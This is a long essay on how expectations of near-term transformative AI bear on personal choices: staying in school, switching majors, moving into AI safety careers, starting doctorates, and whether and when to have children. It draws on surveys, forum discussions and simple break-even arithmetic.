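School pupils are further from starting a career than undergraduates are. In *What I might do if I were a high-schooler in 2027*, Jurković (2026) says he was lucky to be born early enough to spend a career reducing the risks from AI. If he were a pupil now, he would probably go on strike for a pause in AI development. He imagines sitting outside a government building during school hours and asking, on a sign, what he is learning for if AI will either kill him or automate every job. He would hand out leaflets, talk to passers-by and the press, and give up video games during the strike so that nobody took him for a lazy teenager.

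This is a political protest and is little evidence of whether school is a good investment. It relies on school being valuable, because a pupil who gives up something worthless makes no sacrifice. Jurković would consider the damage to his education, "because timelines might be long after all", and would talk to his parents first. He also suggests timed walk-outs, in which pupils give up much less, and thinks making videos might reach more people.

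Leaving school altogether would be a far worse bet than the strike. Full-time workers without a high school diploma earned a median of $770 a week in 2025, about a fifth less than those with one. Even if a 17-year-old could earn that much immediately, the last year of school would pay for itself in about five years. Leaving would also put most degrees out of reach.

### Students are changing subject

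The clearest change in American enrolment is in what students study. Computer science enrolment fell this autumn by about 12% at both four-year and two-year colleges, and by 10% among graduate students. Health programmes grew by 6.2% at four-year colleges and 4.3% at two-year ones.

Technology students were among the most unsettled by AI in Gallup's October 2025 survey. Of these students, 70% had given at least a fair amount of thought to switching fields because of AI, compared with 52% of engineering students, and 25% had already switched (Axios, *AI is making college students change majors*, 2026). Men were more likely than women to have switched (21% against 12%). *College students wary of the job market are changing course* (Gecker and Sanders, 2026) describes Josephine Timperman, who chose business analytics at Miami University in Ohio and then found that AI could easily do much of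 the basic statistics and coding she was learning.

AI also draws some people into college. In Gallup's *College Students Weigh AI's Impact on Majors and Careers*, about one student in seven said preparing for AI and other new technology was an important reason for enrolling, and 12% cited concern about AI's effect on jobs. This may partly explain why total enrolment has held up.

Smaller studies show less dramatic effects. *Excited, Skeptical, or Worried?* (2025) asked 80 high school students whether generative AI had influenced their decision about studying computing. About nine said it had made them keener and eight less keen. In *Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 28 computing students rated their career stress over AI at an average of 4.54 out of 7. Twenty-three gave at least a 4, but 12 of those chose exactly 4, the midpoint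 of the scale. Both samples are too small to explain a national fall of 12%, and the second would not include students who were put off computing entirely.

None of these surveys can show that beliefs about AI changed anyone's choice, since a weak job market for programmers could cause both the worry and the switch. Several randomised experiments may do better. *Adapting to AI*, registered to start in April 2026, will tell some undergraduates at a large state university how generative AI has changed various occupations and give others unrelated information. Its researchers will then link the students' answers to university records to see what they actually studied. Huang, Mao and Shi (2026), in *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices*, describe a similar test of which subjects Chinese high school students intend to choose. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on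 Career Choice*, which runs until the end of December 2026, also covers vocational fields.

These experiments vary what people know about AI and jobs rather than when they expect AGI, so they won't show whether short timelines like Blair's lead students to leave.

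## Should you change your job or career?

A worker who expects transformative AI soon has much the same choice as the student, between spending part of a limited time preparing and spending all of it working. Some workers judge a job by how much they could help prevent a catastrophe, while others mainly want an income that will last.

### Training first or starting now

Suppose three years of training would double everything a person achieves afterwards. If their work will matter for *T* more years, starting now gives them *T* years' worth of output at their current rate, and training first gives them 2 × (*T* − 3). Over four years, they achieve 4 by starting now and 2 by training first. Over ten years, they achieve 10 by starting now and 14 by training first. The options are equal at six years, and on any shorter horizon they achieve more by starting now.

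More generally, training that takes *n* years and multiplies later output by *k* pays off only if

*T* is greater than *n* × *k* / (*k* − 1).

As with degrees, the break-even point comes sooner if the date is only a median. If the annual hazard is constant, this point is *n* × ln 2 / ln *k*, or three years in this example. The table adds three other cases from the debate over careers in AI safety.

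| Training | Later output | Break-even, date certain | Break-even median, date uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of building skills | 30% higher | 4.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Two-year master's | 40% higher | 7 years | 4.1 years |
| Three years of training | Doubled | 6 years | 3 years |
| Five-year doctorate | Tripled | 7.5 years | 3.2 years |

These figures treat a year's work as equally valuable whenever someone does it, which is doubtful for work on AI risk. The master's example comes from the newsletter Multiplier, where someone is considering a public policy degree from January 2027 to December 2028 that would make them 40% more effective until 2036. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the degree would break even. But important decisions about AI will fall both before and after any such date. Multiplier uses rough estimates from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI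 safety researcher, who puts 15% of the importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–32, 20% in 2033–36 and 40% later. With those weights, the degree comes out about 3% ahead.

The author then counts work before 2029 as three times as valuable as work in 2029–36, since fewer people are working on the problem now and it is clearer which companies and politicians matter. Work after 2036 counts for a third. The degree now comes out about a quarter behind. The author admits that these multipliers could be totally wrong, yet the answer depends on them almost entirely. The degree loses as soon as early work is worth more than 1.2 times as much as work in 2029–36. (The author is on a four-year leave from a master's and probably won't go back.)

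The opposing argument is that some people can do very little in the next two years. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, said in a May 2026 interview with the organisation that someone who had spent ten years rising through government might accomplish 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. A person's ability to help grows with time while the value of each contribution falls, so he thinks most people should plan for a timeline somewhat longer than the shortest plausible one. People with established careers, who have less to gain from further training, can concentrate on short timelines.

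A rough calculation in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) supports the same conclusion. In it, preventing an AI takeover is worth 30–50% more if AI research becomes fully automated around 2035 than if that happens by the end of 2027, mainly because the faster transition carries more risk of a few people seizing power. If both dates were equally likely, focusing on 2027 would therefore make sense only for someone who could reduce the risk of AI takeover by at least 30–50% more in that case than in the 2035 case. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could do this.

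A first-year university student did a similar calculation in *Planning 80000 hours at the plausible end of the world*. Rushing into research would achieve 5 units if timelines were short and 2 if they were medium, while building foundations would achieve 0 if they were short and 50 if they were medium. The student would need to be about 91% sure of short timelines before rushing made sense. They admit that the numbers are invented, and the threshold depends almost entirely on the 50. If it were 10, the threshold would fall to about 62%, and some people with short timelines are easily more confident than that.

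### What 80,000 Hours and Todd advise

In April 2025, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours wrote in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that most of the very best ways to do good with a career now come from helping AGI go well. It added that not everyone who wants to do as much good as possible should work on AI.

The advice in 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do* depends on age and experience. Someone over about 25 with a work history should usually spend 20 to 200 hours reading and meeting people in the field, then apply for jobs. Someone just starting out can try for an entry-level job or a fellowship, but will more often need one to three years to build a skill, such as policy work, information security or machine learning engineering. People under 24 should generally focus more on building skills, and people over 30 on using the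 skills they have.

The guide also recommends spending a year becoming 30% more productive. It assumes that even if AGI arrives in three to five years, unusually good opportunities to influence events will continue for another one to ten years, for a total window of 4 to 15 years. By the formula above, the year of training breaks even if the window lasts 4.3 years, so it is a slight loss at the short end of the range and a clear gain over most of it. A reader who thinks human decisions will stop mattering when AGI arrives has less reason to spend a year this way.

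The guide suggests that undecided people try AI work for five years, because they could probably return to their old path afterward. It also advises everyone to have a backup plan in case AGI takes much longer than expected. It recommends that people with no suitable AI role choose something they can do very well, because two years of excellent work elsewhere will lead to more opportunities than four years of mediocre work on AI.

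Todd's advice on personal preparation goes beyond jobs to networks, skills, saving and investing, resilience, citizenship and careful use of information, all of which he discussed on the Future of Life Institute podcast *Reasoning, Robots, and How to Prepare for AGI (with Benjamin Todd)*. He had set out much of this in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024), where he called large savings critical because he expected wages to collapse eventually. He also favoured citizenship of a country likely to control AGI's wealth, and thought long-term debt at a fixed interest rate might be advantageous during a boom. Mowshowitz's warning about borrowing concerned a different case, people who expect never to repay. A fixed-rate mortgage can benefit the borrower in a boom if other interest rates rise, but the borrower still needs an income to cover it if no boom comes.

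### Starting a doctorate

Adam Gleave argues in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024) that a doctorate is usually the best way to become a research lead, someone who comes up with research ideas, picks out the good ones and supervises others. Testing an idea can take six months, but an experienced supervisor can often tell within a meeting whether it is promising, so a student gets far more practice at judging ideas than someone working alone. He doesn't recommend a doctorate for most other roles. Someone who wants to be an excellent research engineer, for example, will learn faster on a good engineering team.

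Gleave estimates that it takes about five years to become a research lead, which makes the path unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within that time. Someone with ten years, he wrote, would still have five in which to contribute. One commenter objected that "within ten years" could mean next year. Another replied that research done after a doctorate needn't be useful in every future. If the training tripled the quality of someone's research, which the commenter thought plausible, it could be worthwhile even if it halved the time left for research. In the table, a five-year doctorate that triples output breaks even at a median of only 3.2 years, which supports the reply, though the tripling is a guess.

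Alex Lawsen, then an adviser at 80,000 Hours, argued in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* (2023) that the choice depends more on how well a person suits a particular doctorate than on timelines. He used a Metaculus forecast that put the median date for AGI at July 2027 but gave a 41% chance that it would take more than six years. After removing the 9% chance that AGI had already arrived, a six-year delay would keep about 45% of a career's value, so a doctorate that slightly more than doubled someone's impact would be worth it. The method is still usable, though the forecast is now out of date.

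A commenter thought Lawsen had understated the urgency. They argued that the AI safety community was growing by perhaps 40% a year, so each early worker made up a larger share of the effort, and that adding people later can't speed up some research. They estimated that an extra year of work now could be worth 3 to 10 times as much as one in ten years. Lawsen replied that a doctorate takes up someone's most junior years, not their best ones, and that senior researchers may become more valuable as the field fills with people who need direction. He added that leaving a doctorate is easier than getting into one.

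Doctoral students also produce research. If a student achieves half as much each year during the doctorate as they would in a job, and three times as much afterwards, the break-even point for a fixed date falls from 7.5 years to about 6.3. Achieving that much during the doctorate requires a topic related to AI risk, and supervisors don't always allow one.

*Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, by someone who left a German doctorate in AI safety, notes that a doctorate takes three to seven years, depending on the country. It argues that academics lack the computing power and access to study the most advanced models, that most papers have no effect outside academia, and that long solitary projects make many students unhappy. Before starting, the author had planned to reassess after a while, and they left when they found they were unhappy, unproductive and no longer convinced the work mattered. They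 still think a doctorate is reasonable for someone who has tried and failed to get a safety job, or who needs several years of stable employment for a visa.

Much of the disagreement is about what the applicant would do otherwise. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* presents a doctorate as a good place to develop a plan when safety jobs are hard to get. A paid research post is better than unemployment on almost any timeline, and a student can leave if a better offer comes. But someone who applies this winter will typically start in autumn 2027 and finish five years later, in 2032. Anyone who takes the November forecasts seriously should accept that they may never finish, and choose a doctorate whose first two years would be useful even without the degree.

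### What switching costs

Todd said in May that people can move into AI risk work within months, though many jobs attract many applicants. He described a standard route: a short course, conversations with people in the field, many applications, and a small project to show employers. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes how one engineer took a similar route into an AI policy operations role in three months. The engineer later left the job and was looking for a new project. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* advises readers to expect retraining and job hunting to take about a year, and to make sure they can afford it.

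*Update from comfort zone to frontiers of impact* records one such search. In the first four months of 2025, the author looked at 73 openings and applied for 27. They did seven work tests, which took 27 hours and paid $1,510, and had eight interviews with five organisations. They counted 50 rejections in all.

Emily Marais, a freelance web designer, was already worried about how AI was changing her field when a video about the *AI 2027* scenario turned her attention to extinction. In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (2026), she describes six months of treating her paid work like a side project. She redesigned one organisation's website and part of another's for free, took courses, and attended a conference where people assured her that AI safety needed her skills. By June she had promising leads but no paid contract.

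Todd says many organisations report a shortage of operations and communications staff. But a commenter on Marais's post, with over 20 years in communications, hadn't noticed any shortage from the applicant's side. Another argued that if demand were so strong, nobody would need months of unpaid work to get hired. Organisations may be short of a few exceptional people and still turn away many competent ones. One reader had watched talented professionals give up after months of trying, and had a mentor who was leaving the field because of family obligations and the need to earn. The reader wondered whether the field was selecting people who can withstand a long period of uncertainty.

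These accounts don't show how likely an average applicant is to succeed, or how many of those hired later leave. The chance of success matters a great deal when deciding whether to resign before finding a new job. If someone stops work for a year to look for a job they consider twice as valuable as their present one, and can return to the old job if the search fails, the search is worthwhile if their work will matter for five years and the chance of success is above 25%. If their work will matter for only three years, the chance needs to be above 50%. A shorter timeline therefore makes the new job seem more urgent but makes resigning to look for it less attractive. Applying while still employed avoids most of the lost work.

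People who find a post may also have to accept lower pay. According to Todd, METR needs technical staff who could earn huge salaries improving AI systems instead. Someone who leaves industry for a doctorate takes a large pay cut, and Gleave suggests living on a strict budget beforehand to make the cut easier. Location is another problem. The research engineering guide's author works from Christchurch, New Zealand, and travels regularly, but thinks people learn much more in a hub such as San Francisco or London. Moving can also split a family, as it did for the parent described earlier, who worked in San Francisco while their spouse and child lived in Boston.

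The claim that five years in AI won't set anyone back is most believable for programmers, managers and writers, who would use the same skills inside and outside the field. A surgeon who stopped operating, or an academic who left a tenure-track post, would find it much harder to return. AI organisations are also specialised. Three years of explaining AI risk to legislators is good preparation for other policy work, but many employers outside policy would struggle to judge that experience.

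### Work that may keep its value

Many people who think about changing career because of AI want to avoid losing their income. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) offers a theory of which work will remain valuable. It argues that the division between routine and non-routine work no longer helps, because AI can learn any task whose results someone can measure, however difficult or prestigious. The paper instead sorts work by the cost of automating it and the cost of checking the result. The examples in the table are illustrations.

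| | Affordable to check | Too costly to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | "Safe industrial zone": images, short pieces of code | "Runaway risk zone": an AI agent running a complex project for months |
| **Hard to automate** | "Human artisan zone": repairing the plumbing in an old house | "Pure tacit zone": deciding which untested person to trust with a company |

In the first zone, pay falls towards the cost of the computing power, even for people who trained for years. Catalini and colleagues expect human work to move towards deciding what AI should do, checking its work and accepting legal responsibility for it, and towards work people value for status or human contact. For an accountant, this would put the work of preparing accounts at more risk than the work of signing them.

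The theory also gives reasons to doubt that checking will be a secure career. People learn to check work by first doing it themselves, and AI is taking over the junior jobs in which they learn (the "missing junior loop"). Established experts face the "codifier's curse", because the corrections and examples they provide become training data for their replacements. Companies may also find it profitable to use AI output that nobody has checked, or to have another AI check it, even if both systems make the same mistakes. Checking could then be important to society without employing many people.

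Todd (2025) reaches similar conclusions about which skills to learn. *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* argues that AI lowers the value of what it can do and raises the value of what it can't, and that average wages will rise before they fall. In the interview summarised by Qureshi, Todd favours complex physical skills, social skills, messy judgement and work that makes AI systems more useful, especially where people would buy much more if the price fell. For example, people buy more software when it gets cheaper, but few would buy more tax preparation.

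The evidence on jobs gives this some support. AI has been good at reading radiology images for years, yet employment of radiologists has grown, and Todd puts their average US pay at around $500,000. He says they spend only about a third of their time on images, so automating that part makes them perhaps 20–30% more productive. Cash machines roughly halved the number of tellers a bank branch needed, but banks opened so many more branches that teller employment rose for another 20 years. It fell sharply once customers moved to banking on their phones.

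Current figures are a poor guide to how long such a reprieve will last. Todd notes that AI improves two- to eightfold a year on many benchmarks. If it could do 0.5% of a job in the first year and improved eightfold annually, it would do 4% in the second, 32% in the third and all of it in the fourth. Employment might therefore look healthy until shortly before AI could do the whole job. There is also some sign of trouble in entry-level jobs, where the missing junior loop would show up first. The New York Fed's figure of 41.5% underemployment among recent graduates is consistent with this, but a weak job market could produce the same figure without AI.

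Todd thinks training for a trade straight away to avoid exposure to AI is a poor idea for a student who could enter consulting, because white-collar pay is still so much higher that plumbers may take a long time to catch up. He suggests looking for white-collar work that relies more on management or social skills, though someone who was already undecided between college and a trade now has a stronger reason to pick the trade.

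Even someone who is sure their job will disappear may do better to wait. Suppose an analyst earns $80,000 in a job that will last five more years, and could train for two years to enter a trade that pays $60,000 and will last until year 15. If they retrain now, they will earn $780,000 from 13 years in the trade. If they retrain only when their job ends, they will earn $400,000 from the job and $480,000 from eight years in the trade, or $880,000 in total. Each year they wait adds $20,000, the difference in pay. But thousands of other analysts may apply for training at the same time, and if that delayed the start of training by more than about 20 months, retraining now would have been better. The analyst can protect themselves while keeping the higher salary by saving enough to live on during the two years of training, and perhaps by taking an evening course.

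### Giving up on saving the world

Short timelines can also lead people to stop working on AI risk. In *Giving Up on Saving the World*, Worley (2026) describes how he decided in 2001, at age 19, to devote his life to protecting the world from superintelligent AI, and how he decided to stop 25 years later.

Unlike Coxon, who resigned from an AI job, Worley had worked mostly for startups and pursued AI safety on nights and weekends. By 2020 he had become more interested in philosophy than in safety engineering, so he began a book meant to help others think clearly about AI, which he finished this year. A fourth concussion in July and a larger role at work then left him little time for anything new.

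Part of his reason for stopping is that the timeline now looks short. He thinks the most useful work now is in policy and politics, which he has long avoided. His existing skills don't fit that work, and he has too little time left to become good at it. Others with the same forecast might decide to do whatever they can immediately, however badly prepared they are.

He still writes to and calls his political representatives, and believes that many people acting together can prevent a catastrophe, as they did with the ozone layer, but he has given up the idea that he would be the one to do it. His approach is close to Todd's advice for people who can't change jobs, which is to donate, explain the issue to others and help build political support for slowing AI down. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on Worley's post, thought that if nothing he did mattered, giving up wouldn't matter either, so he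 might as well keep taking steps in the right direction. Nesov saw the practical choice as whether to do so full-time or in the background.

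## Should short timelines affect whether to have children?

In 2022, someone who had always expected to have children wrote on LessWrong that AI had made the idea distressing. They were reaching the age when they had planned to start a family, just as their own AI timeline was becoming clearer. They asked whether their children would suffer, whether that would be their fault, and how they could look at a child without already mourning its death.

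The replies, like most later discussions, mixed four questions: whether having a child now is fair to the child, whether the parents can bear the fear of losing the child, whether parenting takes time from work that might prevent a catastrophe, and whether someone born now will have a place in an automated economy. The answers can differ. For example, a researcher may think a short life is well worth living but still put off having children because of work, and a couple who expect no catastrophe may worry that their child will never earn a wage.

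### Is it fair to the child?

Julia Wise, a member of the effective altruism movement, has three children with Jeff Kaufman, the pathogen-detection researcher whose savings and donations came up earlier. Wise (2024), in *Raising children on the eve of AI*, argues that if someone will have a reasonably happy life, it is better for them to live and have it cut short than never to be born. Most children seem to her to be having a pretty good time by about age one, so even five or ten more years would be well worth it for hers. Their older children said they were glad to be alive even if humans didn't last much longer. (A child whose parent asks this is not a neutral witness, but it is hard to think of a better one.)

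Several people on LessWrong agreed that a child's happiness doesn't depend on long-term prospects. The person who started the 2022 discussion had suspected that the happiness of a childhood without a future would be false. A parent of a toddler replied that their own childhood happiness had come from books and games, not from thoughts of the future. Another contributor, who had worked for about four years at Nate Soares's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considered themselves among the most pessimistic forecasters. They were having a child that year and were almost offended on young children's behalf by the suggestion that their joy depends on long-term prospects.

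People who defend having children often point out that for most of history, about half of all children died before they were 15, and people had children anyway. Critics reply that those parents didn't know any particular child would die, and assumed that their children would mostly grow up and have children of their own. One critic said that nobody sets out to have a child they know will die of cancer at ten. Critics also argue that smallpox killed children one at a time, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill all of them together.

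The second difference matters more to the parents than to the child. If four children each have an independent 50% chance of growing up, there is a 94% chance that at least one will. If a single event determines that either all four grow up or none do, the chance is 50%. Each child faces a 50% risk in both cases, but a couple who want descendants, or someone to look after them in old age, have good reason to care about the difference.

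The first answer works only against people who are nearly certain of an early catastrophe, and few are. Suppose AI either kills everyone when a child is ten or leaves the child to live to 80. With a 20% chance of catastrophe, the top of Geoffrey Hinton's range, the child's life expectancy is 66 years. With a two-in-three chance, it is 33 years, close to life expectancy in most of the world before industrialisation. Even at those odds, someone who thinks it was acceptable to have children in 1750 would need a further reason to think it unacceptable now.

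The two-in-three figure comes from a LessWrong essayist who wrote that AGI would stop him from raising a family. A commenter replied that he really meant he didn't want to, because he had a better than 90% chance of raising one fairly normally if he tried. When they compared estimates, nearly all their disagreement turned out to be about AI. The essayist thought AI would more likely than not kill everyone within about 19 years. The commenter gave superintelligence a 1% chance of arriving within 20 years, and a 5% chance of killing everyone within a century of being built.

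Wise's argument assumes that the worst possible outcome is death. She says she hasn't properly thought through the possibility of some kind of dystopia or torture, and tells undecided readers to think about it more than she has. Some commenters on the essay thought an AI might keep people alive in conditions worse than death, and one would accept no risk of a thousand years of torture, however good the alternative. If such a future has any real probability, the length of a child's life is no longer a good measure of whether it is worth starting. But a rule against any chance of terrible suffering would have ruled out having children in every past century too, so most people will want to know how large the chance is, and nobody has a good estimate.

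Philosophers disagree about whether parents can wrong a child by having it. Harming someone usually means making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, but a child who dies at ten would otherwise not have existed. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It also applies to waiting, because a couple who wait five years will have a different child, so waiting can't benefit the one they would have had now. Many philosophers conclude that parents do no wrong to a child whose life is worth living. Seana Shiffrin disagrees, arguing that parents impose serious harms on someone who never agreed to them, and that a life that is good overall doesn't fully excuse this. On her view, a high risk of early death counts against having a child. David Benatar holds that being born is always a harm, since the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence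 of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. His argument against having children doesn't depend on AI timelines.

### What would the parents go through?

Parents' grief is a separate consideration, because the parents already exist and can clearly be harmed. One commenter on the essay expected a child to trigger strong protective instincts, and didn't want to feel helpless against a misaligned superintelligence while having less time to do anything about it. Another would rather have one more child to love, even if the fight against misaligned AI was lost. A father of a two-year-old said that if the world ended the next day, he would still be glad of the two years.

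Unlike in ordinary bereavement, parents would die along with their children in a human extinction, so they would mostly suffer from dread beforehand, which can last for decades even if nothing happens. One parent pointed out on LessWrong that every child will die eventually, and that healthy parents don't mourn those deaths in advance. This is less obviously true when parents expect the death in five years rather than 80.

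Dread also depends on what people have been reading. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026), a CNN story published three weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, describes the reaction of Molly Kinder, a 46-year-old mother of three. Kinder had left the Brookings Institution, a think tank, to found an organisation that studies AI's effects on jobs. She had just hugged her four-year-old goodbye and was walking home from her children's elementary school in Washington, scrolling through warnings of human extinction, when she suddenly stopped. She knew the subject well, but said, "I immediately reacted to it as a mother."

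*Ebeveynler Yapay Zeka Korkusuyla Yüzleşiyor* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of the same story, also covers Liz Black, a writer who lives outside Philadelphia. Before having her son three and a half years ago, Black thought for a long time about climate change and other reasons not to have a child, but superintelligent computers weren't among them. Now that fear is constantly on her mind, and she feels that a small group of people is holding everyone hostage. Other mothers look for support in online forums. One travelled from North Carolina to Washington to ask her representatives to stop AI development, and Kinder has proposed a group called Mothers Against Catastrophic Risk.

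These parents already had children, so the warnings came too late to inform that decision, and some of them turned to politics instead. They were also hearing only one side of a disagreement between experts. Two days after Coxon's post, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, told readers in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that they needn't worry about extinction by 2030. He thought that some of what Coxon said was true and some speculative. A parent who read both pieces in one week would have learned little about the true probability of extinction, but might well have become more anxious.

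In 2022, a contributor to the LessWrong discussion warned that when everyone in an online community is frightened, people start to feel what everyone else seems to be feeling, and the fear then looks like evidence. They compared this to the decision not to have children because of climate change, which they saw as an emotional response to a world that seems out of control. They could be wrong about the motives of particular people, but the warning is still a good reason for a couple to step back from the news before deciding.

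Prospective parents have a more practical reason to care about timing. The former institute employee who was about to have a child thought that the first years of parenthood take a lot of energy and happiness before it becomes rewarding, so someone who puts a lot of weight on disaster within two years has a solid argument against spending that time pregnant or with an infant.

The training formula used earlier for careers also applies here. Suppose parents are worse off during pregnancy and roughly the first two years, three years in all, and better off by the same amount in each later year, though many parents would not count a baby's first two years as a loss. If the parents knew the date of the catastrophe, it would have to be more than six years away for them to benefit overall. If the date is uncertain and the annual risk is constant, a median of three years is enough. The catastrophe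 here is one that ends the family's life together. AI that only took the parents' jobs might give them more time with the child. If Hinton's odds are right, a catastrophe will probably never happen, and the early years are no reason to avoid having a child.

### Does a child take time from urgent work?

Only a minority of would-be parents do work that could affect how AI turns out, but they are heavily represented in these discussions. A shorter timeline led one respondent not to have a second child. They thought that much depends on whether someone is working to reduce AI risk and whether a child would seriously interfere with that work, and both were true in their case.

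Suppose a parent takes six months off and then gets 15% less done. Over four years, the parent loses about a year's work, or a quarter of the total. Over 20 years, the loss is about 3.4 years' work, or 17%. The loss is a larger share of a short timeline because the leave comes at the start, and it is larger still if early work on AI risk is worth more than later work. Couples can split the loss unevenly, and they usually do. Wise doubts, especially for mothers, that parenthood makes people more productive or motivated.

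She thinks it is reasonable for people to make major personal decisions however they like, even if their work suffers, and also reasonable to care more about the work than about fulfilment at home. But she thinks it would be corrosive for a field to treat childlessness as a sign of dedication. If people gain status by giving up children, some will do so even though it contributes little, and others who would have been useful will leave. She suggests that parents who want to keep working spend a lot on childcare, which she thinks is still better for the child than not existing. One commenter on the essay said they were too busy to raise children and too poor to pay for much help, but would strongly consider having them if they had a million dollars.

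Forgoing children to have more time to reduce AI risk makes sense only for people who would spend the time that way. This reason therefore doesn't apply to anyone whose job has no bearing on AI risk.

### Will the child have a place in the economy?

*Would you have a baby in 2024?*, a question on LessWrong, opens by quoting a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of Soares's institute. He asked when the last person was born "who'd ever grow into being employable at intellectual labor", and offered 2016 and 2020 as possible answers. Children born in those years will turn 18 in 2034 and 2038. A child conceived this month will turn 18 in 2045 and would finish a four-year degree in about 2049.

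The mixed forecast used earlier, which puts four-fifths of its weight on a five-year median, gives about a four-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2045. So a couple with short timelines should expect their child to grow up into an economy unlike this one, and possibly one without jobs. This is a much weaker objection to having the child than it sounds, because people can live well without working, as children of rich families often have and most retired people do. A person without a wage needs some other income, and in the shared-abundance future they would have it.

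The decision is harder if the owners of the machines keep the proceeds. A child born into that future could never earn the capital they needed and would depend on their parents' savings. If a couple leaves $500,000 to an only child, the child can withdraw 4% a year, or about $20,000. Two children would get $10,000 each. Fear of the permanent underclass is therefore a reason to have fewer children or to save more for each. One commenter in the 2022 discussion thought most people probably shouldn't have children, but made an exception for the rich because their children would escape the worst of what was coming.

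Wise compares today's parents to people in 1750 who trained their children as blacksmiths or shoemakers, trades that factories would later replace. But she adds that it would have been premature to stop teaching those trades then, because the change took a long time. She worries about becoming a crackpot who expects something strange and leaves her children unready for an ordinary life. Her children go to school as usual, partly for this reason and partly because the pandemic convinced her that they wouldn't be happier at home.

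The changes she has made are small and easy to reverse. The family travels more, even when it means missing school, and it got kittens. She keeps her children away from AI chatbots because she thinks the risk that a child will fall into a strange state of mind or in love with an AI outweighs the benefit of early familiarity. A friend suggested that children shouldn't base their self-image too much on a future career. None of this would do much harm if the children turned out to need careers.

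### What waiting costs

A couple who can't decide may prefer to wait a few years and see how AI develops. Unlike a pause in pension contributions, the delay can't always be made up later. In *Realizing a desired family size*, Habbema, Eijkemans and colleagues (2015) estimated how long couples can wait without compromising their chances of having the number of children they want. They simulated 10,000 couples using data on natural fertility and in vitro fertilisation (IVF) success rates, and assumed a gap of 15 months between babies. The table gives the latest age the woman should be when a couple starts trying. HerFamily reports the ages without IVF, and Live Science's *Want 1, 2 or 3 Kids?* reports those with it.

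| Children wanted | For a 90% chance, without IVF | For a 90% chance, with IVF if needed | For a 75% chance, with IVF if needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 32 | 35 | 39 |
| Two | 27 | 31 | 35 |
| Three | 23 | 28 | 33 |

A 30-year-old woman who wants two children and would use IVF has a little over a 90% chance of having them if she and her partner start now. If they wait five years for better evidence about AI, the chance falls to 75%. Waiting reduces the chance much less for a couple who want only one child, since they still have a 90% chance when the woman is 35. Without IVF, a couple who want two children have to start by the time the woman is 27 to have a 90% chance.

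The same wait reduces the chance of having a child far more at 35. A couple who want one child and would use IVF have a 90% chance of having one if they start trying at 35, but less than 75% if they start at 40. According to *Knowledge about the impact of age on fertility*, a review, the chance of conceiving within a year falls from 75% at age 30 to 66% at 35 and 44% at 40. The share of pregnancies that end in miscarriage rises from 16% at 30 or younger to 27% at 40.

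These are averages from a model, and a couple who know something about their own fertility should use that instead. *Notes on Habbema et al. (2015)*, a plain-language commentary, points out that the model is based on the woman's age and isn't reliable if the man is much older. *A population-based survey on family intentions and fertility awareness*, a study of people in Britain and Denmark, cites another simulation, by Henri Leridon, in which fertility treatment makes up for only half of the births that couples lose by postponing. Nearly a fifth of the women and nearly a third of the men surveyed wanted their first child at 35 or later. People with those plans have little room for further delay for any reason, and single people have even less because they have to find a partner first.

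A couple who waits gets information in return, but probably not much. On the mixed forecast, there is a 41% chance that transformative AI arrives during a five-year wait. If it does, the couple will learn a great deal. The world may be safer and richer, with better fertility medicine. One commenter on the essay hoped for this and said he was excited to become a parent after the singularity (the point at which AI transforms everything). Or the world may be worse, and the couple may be very glad not to have a young child.

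In the other 59% of cases, five years pass without transformative AI, and the couple should raise their weight on the slower forecast only from 20% to 32%. Suppose they think that transformative AI, whenever it arrives, has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone at once. A child born today would then have an 84% chance of not dying that way before 18, compared with 86% for a child born after five uneventful years. Few couples would probably refuse at 84% and agree at 86%, and by then a 35-year-old would be 40. If they think extinction is certain once transformative AI arrives, the two chances are 22% and 30%, a difference that might persuade a few more people but would not change most people's decisions.

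Waiting makes the most sense for couples in their twenties who want one or two children, since they lose little, and for people who believe that nearly all the danger falls within the next two or three years. It makes the least sense for a woman in her mid-thirties with a broad timeline. The respondent mentioned above decided against a second child but guessed that anyone who is going to have children should do it soon. The rewards are then more likely to arrive in time, and the children would be older and need less attention during a period of rapid change. Another contributor to that discussion asked the original poster to imagine having no children out of fear of AI and then finding that no catastrophe came.

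### Are people having fewer children because of AI?

Nobody seems to have measured whether short AI timelines affect people's decisions about having children. Kalaycı cites a poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI could seriously threaten humanity's existence, but that doesn't show whether they changed their family plans. Birth statistics can't show an effect yet either, because a couple who changed their minds when Coxon resigned in September 2026 would not affect the number of births until about June 2027. Even then, demographers would struggle to separate the effect of AI from that of housing costs or a weak job market.

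Fear of climate change is the closest comparison, and researchers have studied it for longer. In 2021, a team led by Caroline Hickman, a psychotherapist at the University of Bath, surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 39% said climate change made them hesitant to have children. But most people that young aren't about to have children anyway, so they give nothing up by saying they are hesitant. The Pew Research Center set a stricter test in 2023, when it asked childless Americans under 50 who thought they were unlikely ever to have children for their reasons. Just over a quarter said concern about the environment was a major reason, and 38% said the same of the state of the world. The most common major reason, at 57%, was that they just didn't want to have children.

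Pew let people give several reasons, so the quarter who cited the environment includes many who would have stayed childless in a stable climate. Neither survey followed people to see who later became a parent. A poll about AI would have the same weaknesses and might be even less reliable, because many respondents would be reacting to that month's headlines.

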